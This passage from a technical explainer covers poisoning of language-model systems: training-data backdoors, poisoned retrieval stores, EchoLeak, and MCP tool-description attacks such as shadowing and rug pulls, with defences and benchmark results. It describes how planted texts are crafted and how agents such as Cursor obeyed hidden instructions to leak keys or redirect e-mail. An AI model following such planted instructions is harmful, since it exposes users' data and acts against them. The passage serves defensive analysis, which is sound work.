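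To protect snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted editors' corrections can be applied. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure helps if no editor recognises that a statement is false.

Filters can miss poisoned data that looks good. The filters that Graf's team tested judged whole pages, so a planted comment could get through because the article above it looked good. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference to the result. Attackers can also avoid it by varying the wording. Hu's team, for example, generated their documents from thousands of topics and dozens of styles. Rewriting web pages with a language model before training removed gibberish-type poison but left about two-thirds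 of the false claims intact. Searching for suspicious phrases also has limits, because a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91%.

Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and flagging text that appears between one crawl and the next. These steps all require records of where each item came from and when. The records also let a developer who discovers one poisoned source find everything else that came from it.

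Pellow's 20,000 purchased conversations are few enough for people to inspect. Suppose 90 are poisoned and the engineers read 500 at random. Each poisoned conversation has a 97.5% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of missing them all is 0.975⁹⁰, or about 10%. The engineers would still have to recognise any poisoned conversations they read. Reading samples is almost useless at web scale. If 250 of 260 million documents were poisoned, the chance of a random sample of 10,000 containing any of them would be less than 1%.

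The company can also limit how much any one person contributes. The fixed-count results suggest setting this limit as a number of examples rather than a percentage, since even a 1% limit would let one annotator write 200 of the 20,000 conversations. A limit of 50 would have forced an attacker to control several annotators in most of these experiments. Websites can similarly require accounts and limit how often each one posts, but an attacker with many accounts can get round this.

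### Removing the effect after training

More training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly's team planted one that made models switch language when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers cut the switching to nearly zero in one model, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still switched in up to 30% of triggered cases after 100 such examples. These examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, so a defender would have to know what the attacker planted to write them.

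General clean training is less dependable at removing a backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that it cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks, the rates were slightly higher, at 44% and 55%. A version of the backdoor designed to persist still had success rates of 81% and 74% after both stages. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a backdoor that still worked every time after further fine-tuning on a similar task.

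*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports image experiments in which distillation, training a new model on an old one's answers, removed conventional backdoors but not the one made by relabelling. That backdoor passed to the new model through clean pictures because its hidden rule relied on features that occur in ordinary images.

The most reliable repair is to retrain from a point before the poison entered. This is practical for poisoned support conversations, because Pellow only has to go back to its clean copy of the base model, remove the suspect examples and repeat the fine-tuning. If the poison was in the pre-training text, Pellow can only switch to another model, and the developer has to retrain from scratch.

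Graf's team needed about nine hours on four server nodes with Nvidia H100 processors to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 52 billion tokens. Computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so retraining a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens would take about 50 times as long on the same machines, or roughly 19 days. The developer would then have to repeat all the later training and testing. Retraining would make the model safer only if the developer had first identified the documents to leave out.

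## How does a poisoned retrieval store change an answer, and what limits it?

An attacker who can write to Pellow's retrieval store can change the assistant's answer to the next customer by posting on the customer forum, without waiting for a training run. This works only if the search software selects the post and the model relies on its content.

### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, expressed these requirements formally. Let *D* be the documents in the store, *P* the planted texts, *q* the question, *M* the model and *r* the answer the attacker wants. A planted text *p* has to meet two conditions:

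- Retrieval condition: *p* ∈ Top-*k*(*q*, *D* ∪ *P*), so *p* is among the *k* highest-scoring texts for the question.
- Generation condition: *M*(*q*, *p*) = *r*, so the model gives the attacker's answer when *p* is the only text it receives.

Zou's team defined the generation condition for a single text because a text that leads the model to the attacker's answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages. The attack can still fail, since those passages may contradict the planted text. Mu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that the planted text also has to outweigh what the model learned in training.

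The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeated the question would rank very high but give the model no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

Suppose a customer asks Pellow's assistant, "Can I return a thermostat after opening the box?" The company allows this for 30 days, and an attacker wants the assistant to say no. The table shows invented similarity scores and the resulting ranks, with *k* = 5:

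| Document | Score | Rank in the clean store | Rank with one planted post | Rank with five planted posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post | 0.88 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Four more planted posts | 0.84 to 0.87 | – | – | 2 to 5 |
| Returns policy | 0.82 | 1 | 2 | not retrieved |
| Help page on opened boxes | 0.79 | 2 | 3 | not retrieved |
| Genuine forum post about refunds | 0.63 | 3 | 4 | not retrieved |
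| Supplier's packaging guide | 0.61 | 4 | 5 | not retrieved |
| Shipping page | 0.58 | 5 | not retrieved | not retrieved |

The score measures how closely a text matches the question, not whether the text is true. An attacker can write a post to match one question, so it can score higher than Pellow's returns policy, which staff wrote to cover many. A single planted post reaches the model if it scores above 0.58, but the model also receives the real policy. Five planted posts push out every genuine document, so the model receives nothing that contradicts them.

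### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues tested eight language models on three public collections of questions. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on web pages. Each collection's store holds between about 2.7 million and 8.8 million texts. The attacker knew the questions but could not read the store or query the model. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, even when the attacker had no access to the retriever, the software that selects texts from the store.

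Five planted texts in a store of 2.7 million could make up all the passages the model received for a question, because the standard setting gave it only five. The last column of the table shows this case.

Later attacks use one text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack whose text describes the correct answer as outdated and the attacker's answer as current. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the supposed update more elaborate, with texts that acknowledge the accepted answer, invent events that overturned it, and list institutions that endorse the new one. In one example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

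Lu's team also limited the older attacks to one text. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, did the same with PoisonedRAG in a larger store. These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Attack | Tested by | Planted texts per question | Clean texts in the store | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG | Qian | 1 | 361,000 | 48% |
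| PoisonedRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 127 | 30% to 46% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 127 | 73% to 77% |
| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115 to 127 | 86% to 91% |

ToxicRAG's figures need the most caution. Lu's team planted texts for 100 questions in one small store, so nearly half of its contents were poisoned. On MS MARCO, where the store held 9,139 clean texts, ToxicRAG's success rate was only 61% to 63%, and its lead over CorruptRAG nearly disappeared. The team also tried stores of up to 100,000 texts for HotpotQA, but it did not test the complete collections.

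The experiment shows that a planted text's effect on an answer depends on what it says as well as where it ranks. ToxicRAG changed far more answers than PoisonedRAG, even though a planted text ranked first for only 47% of questions under ToxicRAG, compared with 90% under PoisonedRAG.

### Hidden instructions and EchoLeak

All these attacks plant false facts, but a document in the store can also carry an instruction, such as to add a link to every answer or to reveal other documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts false facts and instructions in different classes. A false statement about returns harms customers who ask about returns, while the harm from an instruction depends on what else the assistant can read and do.

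Planted instructions are also easier to recognise than false facts, at least in principle, because an order addressed to a language model looks out of place in a help document, while a false returns policy looks like any other. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught most planted instructions and raised few false alarms.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) showed that such detectors can fail. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's e-mail and documents, so anyone who could send an employee an e-mail could add text to what it searched. The attack worked like this:

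1. The attacker sent an e-mail containing instructions worded as advice to the recipient. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question related to the e-mail's subject, and Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer.
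4. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker.

The employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

The e-mail still had to meet the retrieval condition, but it did not have to make Copilot say anything false, so fact-checking the answer would not have exposed the attack. The attack could have failed at the last step if the program displaying the answer had blocked images from addresses the model had written.

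### Do laboratory rates overstate the risk?

The experiments may overstate how often these attacks succeed. Zou's team counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the reply rejected it. Qian scored the same outputs from his SilentRetrieval attack in two ways. The success rate was 68.9% when he searched for the attacker's answer, but 57.5% when a language model was used to classify whether the output endorsed that answer.

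Even the stricter score may include some noise. When Qian planted documents with no false claim in them, the judge still counted 21.3% of attacks as successful.

How often the attack succeeds also depends on the model. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted five of PoisonedRAG's texts per question in stores for the three collections. Without a defence, Llama 2 13B gave the attacker's answer to 77–87% of questions, and the newer GPT-4o to 23–40%. Models can also resist claims that contradict very familiar facts. Qian's attack often failed on physical constants such as the speed of light.

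Dilution is another objection. A large store contains more genuine documents that can outrank the planted one or contradict it. Qian measured this effect by adding Wikipedia passages to his store, with one planted document per question:

| Passages in the store | Questions with the planted document in the top 10 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
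| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

A store 50 times larger, with five million passages, reduced the attack's success rate by only about 11 percentage points, so size alone is a weak defence. Added documents help only if they are likely to be retrieved for the same question, and Pellow could index a million pages about thermostats and still have just two that mention opened boxes.

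The attacker also has to anticipate the question. Qian reworded each question in three ways, and for 38.9% of targets all three versions still produced the false answer. But customers of a thermostat company ask many of the same things, so an attacker can guess their questions without inside information. Some attackers avoid the problem by writing texts that rank well for a whole topic. Xu's team reviewed 64 papers on attacks and found that 31 covered attacks that did not depend on knowing the target in advance. Only two of the 56 defence papers addressed such attacks.

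Qian's attack also requires access to the embedding model's internal calculations. Many embedding models are public, which makes this requirement easier to meet. When he tested the same planted documents on five other retrieval systems, the average success rate fell to 39.3%.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a lower figure from a more realistic test, on a system that answers questions about British building rules. An attack counted as a success only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. With five planted passages per question, 33 of 150 attacks (22%) succeeded. The search found planted text every time, even with one passage per question, so most of the attacks failed at the generation condition. The wrong answers were hard to spot because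 the system stated them about as confidently as the right ones.

A success rate of 22% is still serious for Pellow, because a customer who gets a false answer about a safety recall cannot know that the attack usually fails.

### Controlling what enters the store

The most direct defence is to stop strangers from adding documents, but it has received little research. Xu and colleagues counted 42 papers on attacks that begin with material planted in the store, but only four on defences that work mainly at the store.

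He tested one such defence by listing the official documents in a manifest of approved files and filtering out retrieved passages from any other document. The filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions in the main configuration, but accuracy fell by 32 percentage points in a variant that handled another part of the system differently. The filter checks only whether a document is approved, not whether it is true, so it would remove a genuine amendment that nobody had registered and keep a false one that somebody had approved by mistake.

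A manifest works well for building regulations because they come from one publisher. Pellow's forum is harder to protect this way because it is valuable only if customers can contribute. The company could leave the forum out of the store, or keep it in a separate store that the assistant searches only for informal tips. The assistant would then answer questions about returns, warranties and safety from documents that only staff can change, and a planted forum post about returns would not reach the model even with a perfect similarity score.

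This arrangement depends on source labels, so the software should record each passage's origin, author and date, as with training data. The search software can use these labels to exclude a source. Showing the labels to the model is a weaker measure, since the model may give an unverified post as much weight as the official policy.

The label must come from Pellow's own system, because an attacker can put any claim of authority in the text. Pellow planted fake notices of amendments to the building rules, and the system repeated them in all 18 answers tested. Some of those answers still gave the correct value, so checking only the value would have missed the fake notice.

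### Answering from each document separately

If a planted document gets into the top results, the system can limit its influence by not giving the model all the results together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence of this kind called RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage, or small group of passages, separately, and the software combines the answers.

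Suppose a customer asks how long Pellow's warranty lasts. The correct answer is five years, and the search returns ten documents, two of them poisoned:

| Documents | Answer from each document alone | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 genuine documents that mention the warranty | five years | 5 |
| 3 genuine documents that don't | no answer | 0 |
| 2 planted posts | one year | 2 |

The correct answer wins by five votes to two. The planted posts can contribute at most two votes, however persuasive they are, because they cannot affect what the model says about the other eight documents.

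If *u* useful documents lead to the correct answer and *p* planted ones to the false answer, a simple vote gives the correct answer when *u* > *p*. Planted documents also displace genuine ones. In the worst case, two planted posts displace two useful documents, so Pellow would need at least five useful documents in the clean top ten to be sure of winning. With four, the vote could tie at two to two.

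RobustRAG's method is more flexible than a simple vote, because "five years" and "the warranty runs for five years" should count as the same answer. One version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps the common ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords without seeing the documents again. Another version combines the model's predictions for each next word.

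Because the number of planted passages limits their influence, Xiang's team could calculate for each question whether any planted text could make the answer wrong. Their main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. On a set of questions about current events, they certified that 38% of the answers would be correct whatever the planted passage contained. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of the same questions correctly, compared with 69% for the undefended system. It cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and planted-instruction attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

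The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 62% of questions, although many of those answers may survive a real attack. It also fails if there are more planted passages than the calculation allowed for. No method of combining answers can help unless useful documents outnumber planted ones or the system has another reason to trust one source more. Pellow, for example, has only one returns policy, and the vote gives it no more weight than a forum post.

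Questions that need facts from two documents are also difficult, since neither document can answer them alone. Putting more documents in each group would help, but one planted passage would then spoil the whole group.

Qian tested a plain vote against SilentRetrieval. The attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and to 31.4% with ten. One vote in ten should win less often than that. The most likely explanation is that most of the other passages did not contain the answer, so few votes went to the correct one. Voting over ten passages also takes about ten times as long.

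Combining the vote with two changes to the search reduced the attack's success rate to 21.3%, but responses took 11 times as long as normal. Planted documents with no false claim had the same rate, so the real remaining risk may be lower. Qian does not report how many correct answers were lost because of the defences.

### Filtering the retrieved documents

A filter tries to remove planted documents before the model answers, rather than outvoting them. Simple filters look for unnatural text, which catches some older attacks. In Qian's tests, one such filter caught 94.2% of the documents from an attack that produced awkward wording, but only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's fluent ones. People did little better, flagging 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents as suspicious and 7.3% of genuine ones.

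A reranker, a second model that reads the question and each passage together and reorders the results, helped somewhat more. It lowered SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%. When Qian optimised the planted documents against the same reranker, the success rate rose to 51.2%.

Jiao's team looks for groups of documents instead. An attacker who plants several texts with the same false answer tends to produce texts that resemble each other. GuardRAG, which the team published in October 2026, uses that resemblance:

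1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-duplicates.
2. It groups passages whose vectors lie close together.
3. It gives every group of three or more a suspicion score and deletes the group with the highest score.

For a group of *n* passages, the score is

S = cos(*q*, μ) × ln(*n* + 1) / (σ + ε)

where *q* is the question's vector, μ is the centre of the group, σ is the passages' average distance from that centre, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose five planted posts have a similarity of 0.8 to the question and an average distance of 0.2. Their score is about 0.8 × 1.79 / 0.2 = 7.2. Three genuine help pages with the same similarity but an average distance of 0.5 score about 2.2, so GuardRAG deletes the posts.

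Jiao and colleagues compared GuardRAG with RobustRAG using PoisonedRAG's texts and Llama 2 13B. The figures are attack success rates:

| Planted texts | Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| 3 | RobustRAG | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | GuardRAG | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | None | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 5 | RobustRAG | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| 5 | GuardRAG | 6% | 2% | 8% |

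RobustRAG did poorly when five of the ten texts were planted, as expected from its own conditions. With GPT-4o and three planted texts, it made almost no difference, and on two collections the success rate was slightly higher than without it. GuardRAG also restored many correct answers, raising accuracy on HotpotQA from 26% to 86% with three planted texts.

GuardRAG's weakness is the opposite of RobustRAG's. It never deletes a group of fewer than three passages, so a single planted document, which is all ToxicRAG and SilentRetrieval need, will usually get through.

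Genuine documents can also form a tight group. With GuardRAG, the system answered 90% of clean HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 72% after the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages. Pellow's policy, help page and order confirmation might all explain the 30-day limit in similar words, and GuardRAG could delete all three. The study doesn't report accuracy on clean questions without the filter, so the filter's effect on accuracy when no paraphrases are added is unknown.

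An attacker who knows about the filter can spread out the planted texts, but splitting five texts into groups of three and two hardly helped, and the attack's success rate stayed at 6%. When the attacker generated 15 candidates and used GuardRAG's own responses to choose five, the success rate rose to 23%, compared with 77% without the defence. Under this attack, the system answered 64% of questions correctly.

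### Removing one document at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, presented a filter in July that can catch a single planted document. The model first answers from all the retrieved passages, then answers again with each passage left out in turn. For passage *i*, the filter calculates

A*ᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) + 0.5 × max(0, Δ*Hᵢ*)

Here *sᵢ* is the similarity between the two answers, and Δ*Hᵢ* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. The filter discards the passage with the highest score, and the model then generates a final answer. With five passages, the model must generate six answers before the final one if the software cannot reuse an earlier result. Kumar and colleagues count six times the normal number of answers.

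In a test on Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, the filter reduced attack success from 10.1% to zero. The attack was weak even without the filter. A 10.1% rate is consistent with seven successes among 69 questions, so the filter may have had only about seven attacks to stop. Kumar's team did not test PoisonedRAG or an attacker who adapted to the filter, and warned that the zero rate is not a guarantee.

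The filter cannot recognise two planted documents that support each other, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. It can also remove correct information. If only one Pellow document states the returns period, leaving it out changes the answer completely, which makes the document look suspicious. The researchers did not measure the effect on correct answers directly. At 10% poisoning, the correct document stayed among the results about as often as before. At 30%, with a retriever they had trained to resist poisoned text, it stayed among the results for 27.4% of questions, down from 31.8%.

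### Withholding unsupported answers

He also tested a check on the finished answer. A separate model compared each sentence with the cited evidence, and the system withheld the answer if the evidence did not support it. Every configuration with this check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. These configurations also refused many clean questions, which lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points.

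An attack success rate near zero can therefore be misleading, since a system that refuses every question would have one too. In He's main tests, the checker never reported that an answer contradicted its evidence, only that it could not confirm the answer. Attacks that He tailored to the defences did no better than ordinary ones, but an attacker has little to gain from a system that rarely answers.

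Pellow could use such a check for a few high-risk topics, like wiring instructions, and pass unconfirmed answers to staff. Refusing this often on everyday questions would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

### Tracing a bad answer

When a customer reports a false answer, Pellow needs to know which document caused it. The simplest way to prepare is to log the identifiers of the retrieved passages with every answer. An engineer can then inspect five passages instead of the whole store, find the account that posted the false one, and review everything else from that account.

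Automatic tools can narrow the search for poisoned texts. RAGForensics starts from a reported false answer and asks a language model which retrieved texts support it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which needs no report. It measures which words in each passage influence the model most, then looks for those that recur in several passages. These words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted, which engineers can then search for in the store.

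In Chen's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE detected 95% to 99% of poisoned results in just over a second per question. RAGForensics detected 92% to 96% and took about nine seconds. But these rates come from a sensitive setting. A more balanced setting caught about 88% of poisoned results and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. If one question in 1,000 retrieved planted texts, Pellow would get about 130 false alarms for each real attack.

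False alarms rose to 39% when several genuine documents supported the same answer. TRACE also checks for repetition across at least three documents, so it is poorly suited to attacks that plant only one. It requires the model's internal gradients, so Pellow could not use TRACE with a model that Pellow accesses only through a company's online service.

### What deletion and re-indexing undo

Deleting a planted document is much easier than removing poisoned training data from a model. In a simple store, once engineers delete the passage and its vector, the search software can't select it for the next question.

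To remove a poisoned document, defenders have to find every copy. The system may have split the document into several passages, and the attacker may have planted other versions under different accounts. The assistant can also keep giving the false claim if it reuses saved answers for repeated questions.

Some systems copy a document's content into other structures. He's system used LightRAG, which builds a graph of the people, things and rules mentioned in the documents and writes a description of each. In one test, He left a legitimate amendment off the manifest, so the filter blocked its passages. Its wording still reached the model through the graph's descriptions in 14 of the 16 measurable cases. Planted text also reached the model this way. The descriptions did not record which document they came from, so an engineer who deleted a planted document would have no easy way to find what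 remained of it in the graph. Rebuilding the graph from approved documents would remove it.

Re-indexing, which rebuilds the store from its sources, works only if the sources are clean. If the false post is still on Pellow's forum, the next run will add it to the store again. The engineers should remove or block the post at its source, rebuild everything derived from it, and ask the original question again in several ways.

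None of this reverses what happened while the document was in the store. Customers may have acted on false answers, and the attacker already has any information taken through an attack like EchoLeak. If Pellow fine-tuned its model on saved conversations from that period, the false answer may also be in the model's weights, and cleaning the store won't remove it from them.

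## How can a tool's description steer an agent?

A passage in Pellow's retrieval store reaches the model only if it matches the customer's question, but the client normally includes a tool's description whatever the customer asks. An attacker who can write the description can therefore influence conversations that have nothing to do with the tool.

### What the model reads before the customer writes

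Suppose Pellow connects its assistant to two servers, one with the e-mail tool and one with a calculator for heating costs. The client fetches and stores both servers' descriptors before the first customer writes. When a message arrives, the model receives Pellow's standing instructions, the descriptors and the message, in that order.

The July 2026 revision of the standard removed the handshake and sessions that used to begin a connection, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). A client can now ask for the tools directly, and the reply includes a time limit for reusing it, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A client that renewed its copy whenever it expired would fetch the same descriptors 288 times a day, and nobody at Pellow would read every copy.

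An honest descriptor for the e-mail tool could look like this:

| Field | Content | Main purpose | Does the user normally see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `send_email` | Lets the model call the tool | Usually |
| Title and icon | "Send e-mail", with a picture of an envelope | Display | Yes, if the client shows them |
| Description | "Sends an e-mail to one recipient." | Helps the model decide when to use the tool | Often only in part, or not at all |
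| Input schema | Recipient, subject and text, each with its own short description | Shows the model which arguments to supply | Rarely |
| Output schema | A message number and a delivery status | Defines the form of the result | Rarely |
| Annotations | Not read-only, contacts the outside world | Help the client decide whether to ask for confirmation | Not in approval prompts |

The values in the last column vary between clients. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that no client displayed annotations when asking a user to approve a call.

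An attacker can put instructions in the main description or in the description of a single argument. False annotations can work without influencing the model, because they act on the client's program. A server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a client that relies on the label may run the tool without asking for confirmation. Under the standard, clients should not trust annotations from untrusted servers. Clients should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things.

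### Why a tool can do harm without being called

A person might open a manual only after choosing a tool. A language model has all the manuals in front of it while it chooses, and any of them can affect its output. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, write the agent's plan as a function of the user's request *U* and the descriptions *D* of all *n* available tools:

plan = Plan(*U*, *D*(*T*₁), *D*(*T*₂), …, *D*(*T*ₙ))

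An attacker who adds an instruction to *D*(*T*₂) can change the plan even if the plan never uses *T*₂.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated how a tool's description can steer an agent. The company, which develops security software for agents, wrote a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description contained an instruction to read two files before each addition and copy their contents into a spare argument. One file held credentials for other servers, and the other held a private key for logging in to other computers. The description also included a false technical reason for doing this and an instruction to talk about arithmetic in the reply.

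Cursor followed the instruction. It asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show the whole argument, so the key stayed hidden. The tool's function only added the numbers, so a programmer who reviewed it and ignored the description would have found nothing wrong, even though the call also sent the stolen data to the server.

In a second experiment, Invariant connected Cursor to both the malicious server and a trusted server with an e-mail tool. This time the calculator's description claimed that a technical problem required all e-mail to go to a particular address, which was the attacker's. When the user asked Cursor to send a message to someone else, the message went to the attacker. In this kind of attack, called shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. The agent never had to call the calculator. The log showed a call to a trusted tool, and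 the wrong address was visible only among the call's arguments.

At Pellow, a tool description on the heating calculator's server could redirect order confirmations in the same way. The e-mail server would accept the call because the assistant has permission to send mail. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls this a confused deputy attack. The attacker has no authority to send Pellow's e-mail, but gets the assistant, which does, to send it.

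Invariant's experiments proved that the attack was possible in one widely used client. They did not measure how often it works.

### Hostile descriptions, code and results

A harmful tool can have a malicious description, as the calculator did, or an accurate description and malicious code, as the postmark-mcp package did in September 2025. People often call any harmful tool "poisoned" or any harmful server "malicious", which hides differences that matter to a defender.

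The package let agents send e-mail through a commercial service, Postmark. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's official project and published it under the same name on npm. According to the security company Koi, 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every e-mail to the developer's server. These e-mails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

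The model made a correct call with the right recipient, and the package's code added the extra address afterwards. An ordinary program that used the package would have leaked its mail too, and a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the theft. Koi describes the case as assistants obeying whatever a tool tells them to do, which isn't quite accurate.

Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending the attacker between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. This is little more than a week's downloads at Koi's rate, and it may include copies of the clean versions,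 so 300 organisations is probably too many. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

Finally, a tool can return hostile results even if its description and code are not malicious. An attacker might send a user a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in the text. When the user asks about the day's appointments, the calendar tool correctly returns the invitation, and the model may follow the instructions. Model Context Protocol reports that researchers demonstrated data theft this way, with a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. A malicious server can also put such instructions in its own results.

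| | Hostile description | Hostile code | Hostile result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Invariant's calculator | postmark-mcp | Instructions in a calendar invitation |
| What interprets it | The language model | The computer that runs the tool | The language model |
| When it takes effect | Whenever the description is in the context | When the code runs, usually during a call | After a call returns it |
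| Permissions it can misuse | Those of any tool the agent can call | Those of the tool's own program, plus the data it receives | Those of any tool the agent can call |
| Would reading the descriptor reveal it? | Yes, if the reader sees the full text | No | No |
| What the defender must remove | The descriptor, from the client and from open conversations | The package and anything it installed | The planted text at its source and in open conversations |

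One server can combine all three. Pellow could remove a malicious calculator and still have a problem if an earlier instruction had led the agent to change a file or save a false note for later use.

### Changes after approval

Rug pulls work on tools as well as on models. The postmark-mcp rug pull changed the tool's code, but an attacker can also change a tool's description after Pellow's engineers have approved it.

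How easily this works depends on where the server runs. If Pellow runs the server from a package installed on its own machine, the attacker usually needs Pellow to install a new version. If someone else runs the server, they can return a different description the next time the client requests it, without any change on Pellow's machine.

Under the protocol, a server that supports change notices should notify subscribed clients when its tool list changes, and the clients then fetch the list again. This keeps clients up to date but does not require anyone to approve the new text. A malicious server can also skip the notice and wait for the client's stored copy to expire.

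Since July 2026, the specification has forbidden servers to vary their tool lists between connections, although a list may still depend on the caller's permissions. A malicious server could still show a harmless description to a reviewer and a different one to a customer's agent, so a single inspection proves little about what the server will send later. Pinning the approved text, as Invariant recommends, makes such a change detectable.

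A rug pull that uses shadowing is especially hard to notice. Pellow may have approved the calculator months ago and hardly used it since. After the change, the log would contain only calls to the trusted e-mail tool.

### Descriptions that win the model's preference

Some descriptions only make the agent more likely to choose the attacker's tool over a competing one, without telling it to steal or delete anything. Researchers call this preference manipulation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists wording that presents a tool as preferred or more secure than the alternatives.

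Suppose Pellow's assistant can look up deliveries through two tools that do the same job. One has the description "Finds the status of a delivery." The other claims to be the officially recommended and most reliable source. The second tool may give correct answers, but if the model chooses it more often, the tool's operator receives more customers' names and addresses, and more fees if it charges per call.

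Boasts in a tool's description are harder to police than an instruction to read a private key, because developers have good reasons to describe a tool's strengths and a boast can be true. A reviewer can recognise a demand for secrets without knowing anything about the tool, but has to test competing tools to know whether one is the most reliable.

Names can cause similar confusion. The MCP specification recommends unique tool names only within a server, so two servers can each offer a tool called `search`. It advises clients to tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The name a server gives itself is not a safe identifier, because another server can use the same one.

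### What the benchmarks measured

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of hostile tool descriptions. It used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. The researchers wrote poisoned descriptions with help from language models and checked by hand that the available tools could carry out each attack. The preprint has 1,312 test cases, and the published version (Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,348.

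In each case, the agent received the real server's tools, one poisoned description and a harmless request. The attack succeeded only if the agent called a legitimate tool to do the harm. The team tested three kinds of attack:

| What the poisoned description does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the function the user wants but diverts the agent to another tool | The user asks for the time, and the agent reads a private key | 36.7% |
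| Poses as a background check on other actions | The user asks for a new file, and the agent reads a private key first | 26.7% |
| Changes an argument that the agent gives to another tool | The user asks for an e-mail, and the agent changes the recipient | 46.7% |

Changing an argument worked best, perhaps because the agent still called the tool that the user's request required.

The researchers tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 20 settings. The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3 14B without reasoning.

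Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the planted instruction. In 18.9% of failures, it had tried to call the poisoned tool. Wang's team did not count this as a success, although such a call could still send data to the attacker or run hostile code. But the test examined only the calls that a model proposed in a single turn, so a real user or client might have stopped some of them.

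Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool results, and put them in descriptions. These almost never worked:

| Model | Instructions written for descriptions | InjecAgent's instructions moved into descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 41.8% | 0.1% |
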